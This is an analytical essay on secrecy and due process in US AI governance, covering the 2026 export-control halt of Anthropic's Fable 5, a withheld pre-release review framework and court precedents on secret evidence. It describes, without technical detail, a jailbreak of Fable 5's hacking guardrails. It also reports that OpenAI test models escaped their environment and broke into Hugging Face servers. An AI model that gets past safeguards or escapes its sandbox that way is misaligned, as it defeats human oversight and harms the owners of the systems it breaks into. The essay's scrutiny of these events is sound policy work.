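As written, the order restricted only foreigners' access. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that officials wanted the model off the market for Americans too, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone. If that is right, even the order's wording was misleading about its purpose.

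### A private notice that a licence is required

Most exporters can look up whether they need a licence in the Commerce Department's published rules. But the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public draft and comment period that normally come before a new regulation.

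Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says officials have used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Privacy and speed make sense in those cases because a public notice could warn a suspect buyer and a delay could let the shipment leave. Privacy made less sense for the Anthropic order, since there was no suspect buyer to warn and every customer could see within hours that the models were gone.

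Lutnick cited two legal authorities, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

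Anthropic could tell from these authorities which powers the government was using, but not why they applied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also cited a rule about a short list of countries to support a ban on every foreign national, so a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer both needed a licence.

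The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, which was new. Companies had relied on three BIS advisory opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

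Outside lawyers therefore had to work out the government's argument themselves. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggested that the model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. The Harvard essay considered an argument based on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. It found that argument weak because BIS has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department may have had one of these theories in mind. But since Lutnick committed to none of them, government lawyers were free to pick whichever looked best once somebody sued, which the *Chenery* rule does not let ordinary agencies do.

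### What the export-control exemption removes

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out most of the general duties of American agencies to explain their decisions. One section requires them to publish proposed rules, take comments and state the basis of the final version. Another requires them to give brief reasons when they deny an application. Later sections let people sue agencies and let judges strike down arbitrary decisions, a power the Supreme Court applied in *State Farm*.

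None of this applies to export controls, with narrow exceptions. 50 U.S.C. 4821(a) exempts the Commerce Department's functions under the 2018 act from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, which are part of the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress did not write this exemption with AI in mind. A National Academies study notes that a 1979 export statute also shielded the department from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, and that no other major export-control law did so.

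The 2018 act still imposes some conditions. According to four House members who wrote to Lutnick, these include an interagency and public notice process before the department identifies a new technology for control. Judges have also generally kept the power to hear claims that an official violated the Constitution or exceeded a statute, even where Congress has barred ordinary review. A court could therefore still decide whether the order was lawful, but it would be much harder for it to judge whether the order was reasonable.

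The exemption also leaves out section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone may request the department's records on an export control, subject to that act's own exceptions. But the act only covers existing documents. If an official never wrote down a reason, there is no record of it to release, and these provisions don't require the official to write one.

So Lutnick could send an unexplained order without breaking the general law on giving reasons. A customer soon asked a court to decide the separate question of whether he had the power to send it at all.

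### What Anthropic, the press and Congress heard

Anthropic learned the most, though not from the letter. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Officials had described a possible way around Fable's guardrails, but only verbally. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and a report "that we believe is the basis" of the order. Even if that belief is correct, Anthropic had less than a proper gist, because it had to guess which document the case against it relied on.

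Accounts from the government's side suggest that Anthropic knew more than this. According to Transformer, an unnamed official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. If so, the company had heard the main complaint and had a chance to answer it before the letter arrived, which would make the order considerably fairer than it looked. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention any such request.

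The same official told journalists that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security apparatus was "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks. Lutnick's letter had not given this reason. It is quite different from a complaint about faulty guardrails, because Anthropic could repair a guardrail but could only wait for the government to strengthen its defences. Because the official was anonymous, nobody could hold the department to either explanation.

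The public got no official explanation. Just Security noted in the first days that the government had not published the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on Tuesday 16 June. Until then, almost everyone who wrote about the order relied on Anthropic's description of it, and the main voice on the other side was Sacks, who had already left his post. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small. Readers could allow for that bias, but they had no official account to compare with the company's.

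Four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces them. The members asked what facts and tests supported the finding of military-intelligence risk, and who had run the tests. They asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. They also asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, what would persuade the department to lift the ban, and who would make that decision.

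The members gave Lutnick until 26 June to reply and offered to hear sensitive material in a classified meeting. This offer removed the most obvious excuse for not answering. Most of the questions did not require a classified meeting. The department could have named the official who would decide on restoring access, or given the date it first contacted the company, without helping hackers.

The fullest public account from an official came on 14 July, two weeks after the ban ended, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about his budget. Members asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had complained to the White House about the models' guardrails before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call," in testimony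 reported by S&P Global (2026). He said officials had based it on their own evaluation of the risk of letting the model spread.

When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, and that the government independently assesses the most advanced models. He also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the order, and said that "is informed" letters did not require such a review. The committee therefore learned that somebody had done an evaluation, but not what it had found. Members had no dated statement of reasons from June to compare with the testimony, so they could not tell whether Kessler was giving the original reasons for the order or reasons produced afterwards.

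### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that a tester got past some of Fable 5's guardrails (a jailbreak), but they disagree about how much the tester got from the model.

Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. Before the launch, the company, the US and British governments and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the guardrails, and none had found a method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking skills. Anthropic said it had announced at launch that narrower bypasses were unavoidable, and that it relied on monitoring to catch people who used them. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

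Sacks described a much more serious problem. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had shown that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that Anthropic had then put its consumer product ahead of safety, and that the government had used export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. Mayer Brown cites public reporting that the bypass made it possible to find unknown flaws and write working attacks.

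The main dispute is therefore factual, and a technically competent outsider with access to the test results could probably settle it. One cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings said that the testers had asked the kind of questions "normal defenders would ask AI", according to R Street, a think tank that opposed the order. This supports Anthropic, but not conclusively, because defenders and attackers both begin by looking for flaws, and a defender's routine question can also help an attacker. The important question is how much further the model would have gone, and the public descriptions are too general to answer it.

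Two facts make the government's worry plausible. Anthropic itself had warned in April about what this class of model could do. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so if Amazon was the source, it had little to gain from inventing a problem.

Some evidence also supports the suspicion that the order was a pretext. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, stressed that American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

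Later events weaken this suspicion but do not remove it. Within two weeks, officials had asked OpenAI to hold back its own new models, so concern about hacking skills was evidently not limited to Anthropic. But OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties. Officials had also been accused of a vendetta, which gave them a reason to start treating companies alike.

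Just Security suggested that the department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the nature of the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models were likely to face the same restrictions. The department could do this without describing the bypass. Anthropic had already published a rough description, and Sacks had said publicly how bad he thought the result was. A short official statement would have revealed little that was not already in the newspapers, and it would have committed the department to a position.

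The decision to let the models return was equally opaque. In the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He did not elaborate on the company's promise to work with the government on standards for future releases. A rival developer could not have learned from the letter which safeguards to copy.

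### A customer goes to court

The first legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, which had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers might be "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

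These claims all concern the limits of official power, so they can be brought despite the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion was less able than Anthropic to argue about the facts, because nobody had sent it a letter or shown it a demonstration.

The court seems not to have decided whether the order was lawful. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and American courts generally won't decide a dispute once there is nothing left to undo. They make an exception for short-lived government actions that are likely to happen again to the same party, but the plaintiff has to persuade a judge that it applies. An order that lasts eighteen days can easily end before anyone has to defend it in court, so the department may never have to explain how using a chatbot amounts to an export.

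### From secret reasons to secret standards

Lutnick did not disclose his reasons for one decision. Over the summer the administration went further and wrote rules for future decisions, which it also kept from the public. This raises the objection to secret law as well as the objection to secret reasons, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat two companies alike.

The rules come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter. The order deals with "covered frontier models" but does not define them. Section 3(a) directs agencies to create a classified set of benchmark tests to find the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination, according to a second article by Fortune (2026).

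Section 3(b) orders a "voluntary framework" for developers. A company can ask the government whether its unreleased model is covered, and can give officials up to 30 days of exclusive access. The company and the government together choose "trusted partners", who may use the model before everyone else. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this the most important clause in the document.

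The Anthropic letter gave some reason to doubt that the framework is "voluntary". At the July hearing Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concluded that the framework is voluntary in name only. That may be too strong for companies whose models have no unusual hacking skills, but it seems about right for the few at the frontier.

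OpenAI's experience in June supports this. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, the company confirmed that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI had shown officials what the models could do before the launch, and they had asked it to stagger the release. The company called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

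Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) points out that there was no public order in OpenAI's case, which makes a request even harder to examine than an "is informed" letter. Anthropic had a document naming a legal power, which a newspaper could print and a customer could challenge. OpenAI agreed to a request, so a judge would probably ask a customer why it was suing the government over OpenAI's own choice.

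### The framework nobody may read

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August several technology companies went to Washington to review the framework. Forlini (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to show it to anyone else. The official conceded that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

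Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed at the White House said that a covered model is one that has state-of-the-art capabilities, poses national security risks, and is closed, meaning that its developer does not release it for others to run themselves. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that there was no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". If the leak is accurate, even the companies at the briefing had a standard that left officials a great deal of discretion. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether companies may share a model with foreign governments.

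Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had asked four agencies for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It requested the framework's text, legal basis, participants and terms for joining. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House had set up with industry in July for reports of software flaws. The group did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. It sued on 1 September, having received no records.

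The first documents arrived from the White House science office within two weeks. Officials had blacked out nearly everything on the 132 pages except the fact that two senior technology advisers had taken part in the discussions, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still refused to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them in full.

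That letter came with a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each document it is withholding and explains which legal exemption covers it and why. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeal court decision. The judges saw that a person who requests a secret record cannot argue about a document she has never read, and that a court cannot easily argue for her. The index gives both of them information they can use to assess the agency's claims. In effect, it requires the agency to give reasons for the secrecy, separate from any duty to explain the policy itself. This resembles Dennis Thompson's view that officials should justify their secrets openly.

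Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the entries, which fall into three groups:

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege for internal and presidential advice |
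| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | Privilege for internal, presidential and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

The public learned from the index that the rules for the most powerful AI models take up seven pages. The messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already deciding who could use these models before they had finished writing the rules. When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to a draft of the executive order that predates the president's signature and includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers.

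Some of the stated grounds look doubtful. The national security exemption protects only properly classified records, yet in August the White House official said that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, which the rules allow under strict conditions, or a few passages may quote the secret thresholds. Agencies usually black out such passages, because the act requires them to release whatever they can reasonably separate. The government says that it can separate nothing, which is hard to believe because the framework presumably repeats some of the president's public order.

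The privilege for internal advice also has limits. It exists so that officials can speak frankly before they decide. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that it does not cover an agency's "working law", the rules the agency applies once it has decided. A finished framework looks much more like working law than a draft order does, though the separate privilege for presidential communications may still protect it. A judge can read all sixty pages in private to settle these points. No judge had ruled on them by early November, according to Bot Mutiny, and no ruling had surfaced by early December.

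### Whether the framework should stay secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests, because a developer that knew them could train a model to fall just short of "covered". A foreign intelligence service could also learn from them which dangers American testers know how to look for. Protect Democracy accepts secrecy for the tests, since it left the benchmarks and thresholds out of its request.

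There is also a reasonable case for protecting the names of the trusted partners. These organisations hold powerful hacking tools before almost anyone else, so a published list would show thieves and spies where to look. The government says it drew the names from customer lists that AI companies gave it in confidence. In its briefing *New AI Executive Order*, the law firm Jenner & Block expects the framework's confidentiality protections to be critical to developers who want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public records requests. A company that feared disclosure might stop volunteering its models, and the government would lose its early look at them.

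Defenders could add that a voluntary scheme binds nobody, and that officials regulating something new need room to change their minds. The first point holds only if the scheme really is voluntary, which is hard to maintain given Kessler's remark about "tools". The second point is Schauer's worry about committing too early, and it is a good argument for a short, provisional document that officials revise often. The framework is short, at seven pages, but this argument does not explain why only some companies may read it.

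This selective disclosure is the weakest part of the government's position. Officials have already shown the framework to the largest developers, so they are mainly keeping it from smaller competitors, customers, legislators and outside safety researchers. Protect Democracy argues that companies left out of the arrangement cannot find out why or what they are missing, and that nobody can rule out favouritism in the choice of partners. It also argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen.

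The complaint also makes a practical argument about safety. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on what went wrong, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. Researchers now working on fixes cannot tell whether the government's review would catch a similar failure. The OpenAI case shows that people can publish a good deal about a dangerous event within weeks, though the comparison is not quite fair, because a report on a past incident gives less away than a test that officials plan to use again.

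Officials could keep the tests and names secret and still publish the procedure: how a company applies, how long a review takes, what kinds of danger count, how officials choose partners, how a company can appeal, and which law authorizes it. Withholding the legal basis is the hardest to justify, because it contains no technical detail that could help an attacker. Mayer Brown notes that once the Commerce Department knows which technical features concern it, it could list them publicly in a holding category that its export rules keep for new technologies. Every developer would then see the same threshold. Anthropic wants Congress to create a statutory process for blocking unsafe models.

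When asked at the July hearing whether the administration would set public, industry-wide rules for evaluating these models, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). The framework was finished less than three weeks later, but the White House kept it private.

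## Secret evidence in US foreign-ownership cases

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that the government had evaluated Anthropic's models, but did not say what it had found. A company that loses property to a national security order can sometimes learn more than that by going to court. The leading American ruling on how much it can learn dates from 2014 and concerns four wind farms in Oregon.

### An order to sell, without an explanation

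Ralls Corporation was an American company owned by two Chinese executives of the Sany group, a Chinese manufacturer. It looked for US sites where it could put up Sany's wind turbines and show that they worked. In March 2012, as Judge Henderson recounted in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), it bought four small firms that held the land rights, permits and contracts for the wind farms. The sites lay in and around airspace that the Navy restricts for training flights and bombing practice. At the Navy's urging, Ralls moved the one site inside the restricted zone, but the new location was also inside it.

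The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury Secretary, reviews deals that could give foreigners control of an American business. Ralls sent the committee a 25-page notice arguing that the purchase posed no threat, answered its questions and gave a presentation. On 25 July the committee ordered Ralls to stop building. On 28 September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the four firms within ninety days and clear the sites.

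In his order, the president cited "credible evidence" that Ralls "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". These words come almost directly from the statute, so Ralls learned that the president thought the legal test was met, but not why. When the Treasury Department announced the order, it mentioned the company's Chinese owners. Ralls could not assume that the location was the problem, because other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace, as the government's lawyers later conceded. The concern might have been the turbines, the owners, or a claim Ralls had never heard and could easily have disproved.

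### How the court arrived at its rule

The statute bars courts from reviewing a president's decision to block a deal. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that this bar covers the decision but not the procedure that led to it. A statute blocks a constitutional claim only if there is clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant it to. Ralls could therefore challenge the fairness of the process leading to the president's decision, but not his judgment that its wind farms were dangerous. A company that received a letter like Lutnick's could probably bring a similar challenge, despite the export-control exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act.

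Ralls relied on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking a person's property without due process of law. The government replied that Ralls had no secure property to lose, because the company had bought the firms knowing that a president might undo the deal and had not sought approval first. The court disagreed because Oregon law had made Ralls the full owner on the day the sale closed, and the committee's rules let buyers seek approval before or after a purchase.

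American courts decide how much procedure an owner is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake (and how far a better one would reduce that risk), and the government's interest, including the burden of providing more procedure. Ralls had property worth $6 million at stake. The risk of a mistake was considerable, because a company that doesn't know the case against it can't respond to it directly. Against this, the court accepted national security as a substantial government interest.

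Henderson took this balance from earlier cases about groups that the State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. In 2001 the same court had held that one such group, with only a small bank account at stake, must be allowed to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. In those cases national security justified withholding only the classified material. The judges were not sure that a reply would change anyone's mind, but they refused to assume that it would be pointless.

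Under the resulting rule, officials must give the company notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence before the president blocks a deal. Ralls had received none of these, which the court called "a clear constitutional violation".

The president had used both classified and unclassified evidence, and Ralls had no right to see the classified part. The president also did not have to disclose his thinking on sensitive questions. At the hearing, the government raised executive privilege, which protects some confidential communications within the executive branch. The court left that claim to the trial judge.

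The rule therefore entitles a company to documents but not to an explanation of how officials used them to reach the decision, which is almost the reverse of a duty to give reasons. It also leaves the classified evidence untested, since Ralls could not see it and no judge could review the conclusion the president drew from it.

### What Ralls got

The trial court ordered the committee to give Ralls its unclassified information and the factual findings behind its recommendation. Ralls could then reply in writing, and the committee would send the president an updated recommendation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Mayer Brown's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* (2014) reported that the committee produced 3,487 pages on 21 November 2014. Ralls had been told nothing two years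 earlier, and the size of the file suggests that officials could have disclosed much of their case from the start.

Ralls and the US government settled in November 2015 and dropped the lawsuits each had filed, according to Welitzkin's *Lawsuit settlement seen as unlikely to affect CFIUS* (2015). fDi Intelligence reported that Ralls still had to give up the wind farms but could choose the buyer. Neither side released the terms, according to North American Windpower's *Wind Developer Ralls Corp. vs. U.S. Government*. *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History*, by the law firm Steptoe, suggested that both sides wanted to keep what they had won and avoid the risks of further litigation. Because the case settled, it is weak evidence on whether seeing the file helps a company change the government's mind.

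The ruling also bears on the problem Legion LegalTech faced when the Commerce Department lifted its controls a week after Legion sued. The court held that Ralls could still challenge the committee's order, even though the president had replaced it after only fifty-seven days. As a rule of thumb, the judges treat government actions of less than two years as too short to litigate fully, provided that actions of that kind are typically that short. Orders from the committee can't last more than ninety days. Export-control letters usually have no such limit, so a company would find it harder to argue that an eighteen-day ban was typical.

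### TikTok and the evidence for judges only

Ten years later, TikTok challenged a federal law in the same court, arguing mainly that it violated freedom of speech. Congress had passed the law in April 2024. It would effectively ban TikTok, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold the American business by 19 January 2025. The government feared that China could use the app to collect Americans' data and secretly manipulate what they saw.

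To defend the law, the government filed classified evidence with the judges and gave TikTok a version with passages blacked out. Lawyers call a filing *ex parte* when only one side and the court see it. Showing evidence to a judge alone lets someone outside the executive branch examine it without making it public, but the judge hears only one side. A judge can notice that a document contradicts itself but may miss an error that an engineer at the company could quickly point out.

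TikTok complained about these filings in its *TTI v. Garland Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024). According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, TikTok's lawyers had earlier tried to keep the classified evidence out, and proposed as a fallback that the court appoint a special master, an outside expert who helps judges with facts or procedure. On 6 December the D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the law and denied the request for a special master as moot, because it had now decided the case. It responded to the objection to the classified filings by saying that its decision rested "solely on the unredacted, public filings", but in a footnote it let the government file the classified material. The Supreme Court also upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), issued on 17 January, and said in a footnote that it relied only on the public record.

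The judges could rule without the secret evidence partly because the public evidence was substantial. It covered the data TikTok collects, Chinese laws that require companies to help the state, and former employees' accounts of American data reaching ByteDance staff in China. It also included officials' reasons for rejecting TikTok's proposed security agreement after more than two years of talks. TikTok knew far more about the case against it than Ralls had.

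The courts also deferred to the government's predictions. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's "informed judgment" that this might happen, and said that the result would be the same even if it resolved every supposed factual dispute in TikTok's favour. The Supreme Court relied on the data argument alone, but also gave the government's predictions substantial respect. Judges who defer this much rarely need secret evidence, but the company also gains less from seeing the evidence, because predictions are harder to disprove than facts.

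Congress made this decision itself, so it did not have to explain it to TikTok as an agency might have had to. TikTok argued that Congress should have made findings to justify singling it out, but the D.C. Circuit held that legislators do not have to compile the kind of record that agencies do.

Neither court said that using the classified evidence would have been unlawful. Justice Neil Gorsuch came closest, in a separate opinion that no other justice joined. He was pleased that the Court had declined to consider evidence "shielded from petitioners and their counsel", and wrote that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns". He quoted a 1959 decision, which Henderson had also used, for the principle that the government must normally disclose its evidence so that the person affected has a chance to show it is untrue. But he accepted that there might be a way to handle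 classified evidence that gives the other side a similar chance, and suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules might look for one. He had two weeks to consider the case and called his observations tentative.

### Whether to believe a claim of secrecy

In all these cases, somebody has to decide whether information is too sensitive to share. American judges mostly follow the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about evidence that the government wanted to keep out of court altogether. In October 1948, a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. The crash killed nine people, including three civilian observers whose widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

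The Secretary of the Air Force refused, saying that the plane had been on "a highly secret mission". The Air Force offered instead to let the widows question the three surviving crew members about anything that was not classified. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report so he could check the claim. When the government refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as proved and awarded damages.

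The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and that a judge must then decide whether the circumstances justify the claim. If there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets, the judge should not insist on reading it, even in private. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim, but no need can override the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The justices found a reasonable danger without having seen the report.

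There are reasonable grounds for such trust. Judges are not intelligence analysts, and a detail that seems unimportant to them may be the last piece a foreign intelligence service needs. Mistaken disclosure is also irreversible, whereas a court can later correct a mistaken refusal to disclose. Finally, requiring a senior official to make the claim personally and formally gives that official something to lose by lying.

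In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, discovered online that the government had declassified its accident records, and she ordered them. The families said the accident report contained nothing sensitive. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original state secrets case papers not fraud court* says the records mentioned "secret electronic gear" without detail and otherwise described the negligence that caused the accident. A book by Barry Siegel reached much the same view, according to ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*. If they are right, the Air Force had an embarrassing reason to withhold the report, and the Court's test gave judges no way to detect it.

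The families sued again, arguing that officials had defrauded the court and led the widows to settle for 75% of the original award. The Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, rejected the claim. In *Herring v. United States of America*, Aldisert (2005) required proof that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud aimed at the court itself, and that the court had been deceived. He then asked whether the Air Force's sworn statements could be read as true. The Secretary had objected to disclosing the plane's mission "or information concerning its operation or performance". If "its" meant the bomber and not just the electronics, the objection covered a report on how the bomber failed. The widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s, and that was enough to defeat the charge of perjury.

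In a footnote to the ruling, Aldisert said he did not need to decide whether the report held real secrets. He did give examples of details that might have mattered: the name of an electronics squadron, and the mission's need for an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or above. He added that courts would owe the government some deference on such details, because nobody can be certain what would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

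His examples also suggest that in 1950 the trial judge could have read the report alone, blacked out the squadron and the altitude, and given the widows the account of the engine fire. A private reading like this is much less troubling than a trial on closed evidence, because the judge is only checking whether a document is secret, not using it against anyone. By 2005 the families had to overcome a final judgment as well as the claim of secrecy.

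### The Ralls rule applied to a halted model

Suppose a federal agency plans to order a developer to switch off a model that gave novices a nerve-agent recipe. The developer's stake would be its rights in the model and its contracts with customers, and American law treats valid contracts as property. A judge ruled for Anthropic on due-process grounds in 2026, so this kind of protection can reach an AI company. If the agency had to follow the rule in *Ralls*, it would have to divide its file roughly as follows:

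| Item | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Notice that the agency intends to halt the model | The developer receives it |
| A university's unclassified test report, including the questions that produced the recipe | The developer receives it |
| An employee's unclassified complaint that the company faked its safety tests | The developer receives it, unless a judge lets the agency hide the name |
| A chance to answer this evidence before the order takes effect | The developer receives it |
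| Intercepted messages showing that a foreign group used the model | The agency withholds them as classified |
| A classified threshold that the model crossed | The agency withholds it |
| Legal advice to the head of the agency | The agency withholds it if a judge accepts a claim of privilege |
| The head's own thinking on sensitive questions | The agency withholds it |

The rule protects only the company, so the public would receive nothing. The developer might not get a hearing before officials act. American courts let officials act immediately in a real emergency if they hear the owner soon afterwards, and a working nerve-agent recipe would probably count as an emergency.

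The rule depends on whether officials have classified a document, which is a poor guide to what the developer can safely see. If the tests took place in a government laboratory and officials classified the results, the developer would not get the testers' questions, which it needs to repair the model. Britain and some European courts try to address this problem with gists and special advocates, but *Ralls* requires neither.

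A change in the law could also weaken the rule. Henderson distinguished Ralls's property from rights that a company holds only under a licence the government can revoke at any time. If Congress required AI developers to hold such licences, officials might be able to withdraw one without showing the developer any of the evidence.

*Ralls* also leaves open what happens when all the evidence is classified, since the government in that case admitted to using both classified and unclassified evidence. Read literally, the rule would then require only notice and an opportunity to reply. The developer would know that the agency meant to switch off its model but would have to guess which accusation to answer.

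## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and two courts' rulings

President Obama never told Ralls why its wind farms were a threat. But when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain in March 2026, an official gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum that government lawyers later filed in open court. Judges could therefore examine whether the stated reason was the real one, and a federal judge in California decided that it was not. A month later, two of three appeal judges in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different statute.

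### The dispute over two uses

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn officials asked the company to drop its restrictions on military use and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses".

Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the first, and that the people who wrote the surveillance laws had not anticipated what AI makes possible. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. It objected to a supplier having any say in the matter.

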